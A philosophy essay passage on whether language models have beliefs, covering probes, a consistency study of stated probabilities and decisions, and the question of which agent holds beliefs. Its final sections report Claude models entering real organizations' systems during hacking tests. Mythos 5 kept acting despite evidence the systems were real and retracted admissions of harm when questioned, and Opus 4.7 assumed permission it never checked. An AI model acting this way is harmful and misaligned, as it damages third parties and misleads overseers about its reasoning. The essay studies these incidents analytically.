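So far, researchers can produce only fragments of a thought log. A complete one may be impossible, because a system's beliefs, like Karl's beliefs about rain, may form an endless list. There is also no complete theory of which computational states amount to which attitudes, and current methods each have gaps. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who really believed the tower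 was in Rome would presumably have thought of it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this "chain of thought" can leave out or misstate what led to the answer, so it can't simply be read as a thought log.

Researchers also use probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules or description of the board. Probes could still detect from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activations to change the colour of a piece, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was keeping track of the board and using that information to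 choose its moves.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, an engineer whose evidence about traffic leads her to expect no more than 20 lorries on a bridge at once may still design it as if 50 will cross, because a collapse would be so bad. A probe that found "50 lorries" in her brain while she worked would not show whether she believed it or only accepted it. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers also need to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does. Lewis could agree, since he holds that a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects, and a probe usually examines only a few of these.

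A thought log would also face the indeterminacy that Lewis's interpreter faced. A chess program, like Karl with his umbrella, could have a second interpretation that fits its behaviour equally well. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave several interpretations open. Language models add a further difficulty, because their attitudes might be mainly about words. When a model completes "The capital of France is", one log could record the judgement that Paris is the capital, and another the judgement that "Paris" is the most likely next word. The two logs imply different completions for popular myths, where the most likely continuation is false. When no such test decides between the logs, the thought log could record only what they have in common, as Lewis suggested for creatures that belong to more than one kind.

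### Are models stable enough to have beliefs?

Interpretationists can start from a model's behaviour rather than its activations. According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 criterion, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this criterion and test whether models meet the part about belief.

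Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world according to most leading theories of representation, and the Othello model is one of their main examples. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Models that write software can divide a large job into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails, which is evidence in favour. On the other hand, models get their goals from the user, normally start each session with no memory of the last, and can give a very different answer when the wording of a question changes slightly. Getting goals from someone else seems a minor obstacle, since employees do so too, but Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious one.

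They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess in one session has no interest in the poem another agent wrote in an earlier one. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and produce whatever answers serve it, in which case its inconsistent answers would be lies. The second reply could explain almost any output, so it needs separate evidence, as does the suggestion that people who bet badly are only playing for amusement.

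### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, each case was a patient's profile, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and the question was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, each case was the materials for a social science experiment, and the question was whether one group's average result would be higher than another's.

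Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these let the model choose its own standard, and the other 12 set a standard in one of three forms. The table shows the three forms for a threshold of 20 per cent.

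| Form | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. |
| Costs | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. |
| Bet | You gain 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point if not. |

A model with a degree of belief of 0.3 should answer yes to all three. The bet, for example, is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points.

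If a model has a degree of belief about a patient, that one hidden number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probabilities a model states are scattered around the hidden number, and that the model becomes more likely to say yes as the number rises. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and their rule for decisions comes to this:

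odds of a yes = (odds of the hidden belief ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

β measures how sharply the model distinguishes cases above the threshold from cases below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2. The model says yes about one time in six when its hidden belief is 0.1, half the time at 0.2, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.4. If β were 10, the model would almost never say yes at 0.1 and would almost always say yes at 0.4.

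It is important that the rule is simple because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, one number could encode any behaviour if the rules connecting it to the answers were complicated enough. An interpreter who allowed such rules could ascribe any belief she liked to the model, just as an interpreter who used a contrived inductive method could ascribe any belief she liked to Karl.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the threshold and β for each prompt from most of the cases. In the remaining cases, they inferred the hidden number from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred it from the decisions and predicted the stated probabilities. For the strongest models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in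 the answers. Predictions for the weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference for any model.

Smolin and Wilder tested the models on a form of decision, or a whole field, that they had not used to estimate the rules. The strongest models remained predictable, but the weaker ones became considerably harder to predict. The weaker models may be even less orderly than the results suggest, because Smolin and Wilder left out every case in which they could not read all 16 answers. This removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for one older model, Llama 3.1 70B.

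An interpreter who wants to know a strong model's degree of belief can mostly just ask. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models' statements were a poorer guide. These models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this. In the strongest models these effects largely disappeared, and the thresholds came close to those in the prompts. This partly answers Friedman and Duede's worry, since a model that merely accepted a diagnosis for practical purposes should have shifted its estimate as the stakes changed.

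These results measure consistency, not truth. A model that consistently overestimated everyone's risk of kidney disease could do well on the test, so the test allows for false beliefs in a way that simple charity does not. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Block, who imagined a machine that looks up its replies, would take that position.

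### What the test leaves open about goals

The test reveals much less about what models want. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt specified the goal, so a correct answer shows that the model can follow instructions. The model's answers did not affect any patient, and it neither gained nor lost points for them.

The remaining decision provides a little more evidence. If a model recommends screening whenever its degree of belief in disease is above 0.1, it is behaving as if missing a case were nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. But it might do this because it cares about patients, because it has read medical guidelines, or because its trainers rewarded cautious answers. To tell which, an interpreter would need cases where these explanations lead to different recommendations, such as one where following a guideline would plainly harm the patient.

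### Do the answers mean anything?

When a model outputs "0.2", Smolin and Wilder take it to be stating a probability of 0.2. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would say that it isn't stating anything. They argue that words have a particular meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intentions determine whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. If she intends the animal, that is what she means, even if everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat.

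Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't have these intentions, even unconscious ones. Models process tokens, which often don't correspond to words, and learn in training which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for language. A model's output is therefore like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. Readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They can still learn from it, for example that bats can fly.

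One might reply that a model's output inherits its meaning from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this idea, although they think it has trouble with cases where a model refers to something new. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals instead to the intentions behind a model's design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. But they argue that if a community had written the same sentences as English speakers and meant very different things by them, a model trained on those sentences would have ended up with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning.

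Their case against intentions is weak where it claims that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only at the start of processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then revises the encoding of a word based on the words before it. By the last layer, "bat" can have quite different activations in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. The model therefore has internal states that could distinguish the two meanings, though whether such a difference amounts to an intention is a further question.

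Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an interpreter can treat a model's output as behaviour, just as she treated Karl's shouts before she knew what they meant. This is easiest when the model controls other software. A command that deletes a file does so whatever anyone takes the command to mean. If the model always checks for a backup first, and doesn't delete the file when there is none, the interpreter has some evidence about its goals that doesn't depend on treating its words as testimony.

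### What is a model's "place"?

To apply improved charity to a model, the interpreter has to decide what the model's place includes. Karl's place consisted of his evidence and training. A model's place includes its training text, which is far more than anyone could read, and the current prompt and conversation. It may also include a role that the prompt assigns.

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers. The model's prompt says the shop closes at six, but since Monday it has closed at five. The model tells a customer that the shop closes at six. An interpreter who followed simple charity would assume the model knew the correct closing time, and might conclude that it was lying. Under improved charity, she would say it had made an explicable error, since she would have believed the prompt too. If the customer then uploads a photo of a notice with the new hours and the model still says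 six, the error is much harder to excuse.

If a prompt asks a model to play a sea captain of 1700 who thinks that California is an island, the model will say that California is an island, just as Karl shouts "Ionlay!" in a hunting game. When a model plays a role like this, the interpreter should ascribe to it a belief about what the captain would say. She can check this by asking the model to plan a real drive from Nevada to Los Angeles.

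A model's training is as hard to classify as Karl's, because it both supplied the model's evidence about most subjects and determined how the model responds to new evidence.

It is also unclear which agent has the beliefs. They might belong to the weights, which are the same in millions of conversations; to an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation; or to a persona, a character that can appear in many conversations. To test how much instances of the same model differ, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about 30 cases in each field. They sampled five separate passages of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage the model had written. Answers that followed one passage still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though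 usually less well than answers that followed the same passage.

It therefore seems best to ascribe some beliefs to all instances of a model and others to a single instance. Nearly every instance will treat Paris as the capital of France, but one instance may have come to suspect, through its own reasoning, that a certain player is a werewolf. Lewis's later theory suggests how to combine the two kinds of ascription. The weights are like Karl's kind because they determine what a pattern of activations typically does, and the instance is like Karl because it has that pattern now.

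It is more doubtful that personas have beliefs and goals. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) discusses users who say that a new being has emerged from weeks of conversation with a chatbot. They give it a name such as "Aura" and say that it has its own beliefs and projects. The interpreter can ask whether positing Aura helps her predict anything she could not predict from the model's weights and the conversation so far. If pasting the old conversation into a new session brings Aura back unchanged, "Aura" may be a convenient name for how this model responds to that text.

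### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had entered other organizations' computer systems during tests of its hacking abilities. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic thought at first that Claude had taken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and partly withdrew this explanation. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

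A model might continue an exercise that harms real systems because its evidence supports its false belief that they aren't real, because it neglects evidence that they are, or because it doesn't mind harming them. We can't tell which from its behaviour on one occasion. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 10 to the model and harming a real organization would be a loss of H. If q is its degree of belief that the system is real, it will continue as long as q × H is less than 10. The expected loss is 5 both for a model with a q of 0.01 and an H of 500, which is careful but mistaken, and for a model with a q of 0.5 and an H of 10, which hardly cares about the harm. An interpreter could separate the explanations by changing what the model sees.

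| Explanation | Response to signs that the system is real | Response to a plain statement that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| False belief that fits the evidence | changes its mind and stops | stops |
| Neglect of evidence | keeps its belief and continues | stops |
| Indifference to harm | changes its mind and continues | continues |

Anthropic ran tests of this kind by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from the edited versions. The most worrying results concerned Claude Mythos 5. At one point in its record, adding signs that the system was real raised the rate at which it said the system might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of the reruns, the same as before, which looks like indifference to whether the system was real. But when the record included an explicit statement that the system was on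 the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Complete indifference therefore doesn't fit. On the figures above, a model that continues when q is 0.5 and stops when q is 1 must put the harm somewhere between 10 and 20. It would mind harming a real organization, but not much more than it wanted to finish. (Saying that something might be real isn't the same as having a degree of belief of 0.5, so this is only an illustration.)

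Anthropic also tested for neglect of evidence by showing other instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. These instances judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps. The test resembles improved charity, with the other instances in the role of interpreter. However, they were not quite in the original instance's position, because they saw each piece without the earlier context, including the prompt that described a simulation. An agent that has been told that everything around it is simulated has a good reason to discount realistic details.

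Improved charity can excuse the model's early belief that it is in a simulation, but the excuse gets weaker as evidence that the system is real accumulates. Suppose the prompt justifies a degree of belief of 0.99 in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is three times as likely if the system is real. After five independent pieces, the justified degree of belief falls to 0.29. A thorough simulation would include many realistic details at once, so the pieces are not really independent and the fall should be slower.

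Other results are better evidence of bias. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might have real effects, but this fell almost to zero later in the record. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question came as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it gave some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7 per cent of the time. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent or less without any new evidence about the system.

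The other models need different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company but usually said that it had permission. Further signs that the company was real didn't change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. So its main error was about whether it had permission, which it hardly ever checked. An unreleased research model investigated whether its surroundings were real but reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. When Anthropic gave it an approved way to abandon the task, it always did so soon after losing its original target, which suggests that it wasn't determined to attack anyone.

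Anthropic judges that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, most seriously Mythos 5. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Its tools for reading activations weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it never expressed, but Anthropic regards those results as inconclusive. This judgement fits the evidence better than the July explanation. Bias and recklessness are harder to separate, because a model with a strong enough goal of finishing may come to believe whatever allows it to continue. Friedman and Duede's distinction suggests that Mythos 5 may instead have accepted as a working assumption that it was in a simulation, without ever settling whether it believed this.

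Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. A model could behave this way if it would never harm a real system, but also if it calls its surroundings simulated whenever it wants to carry on.
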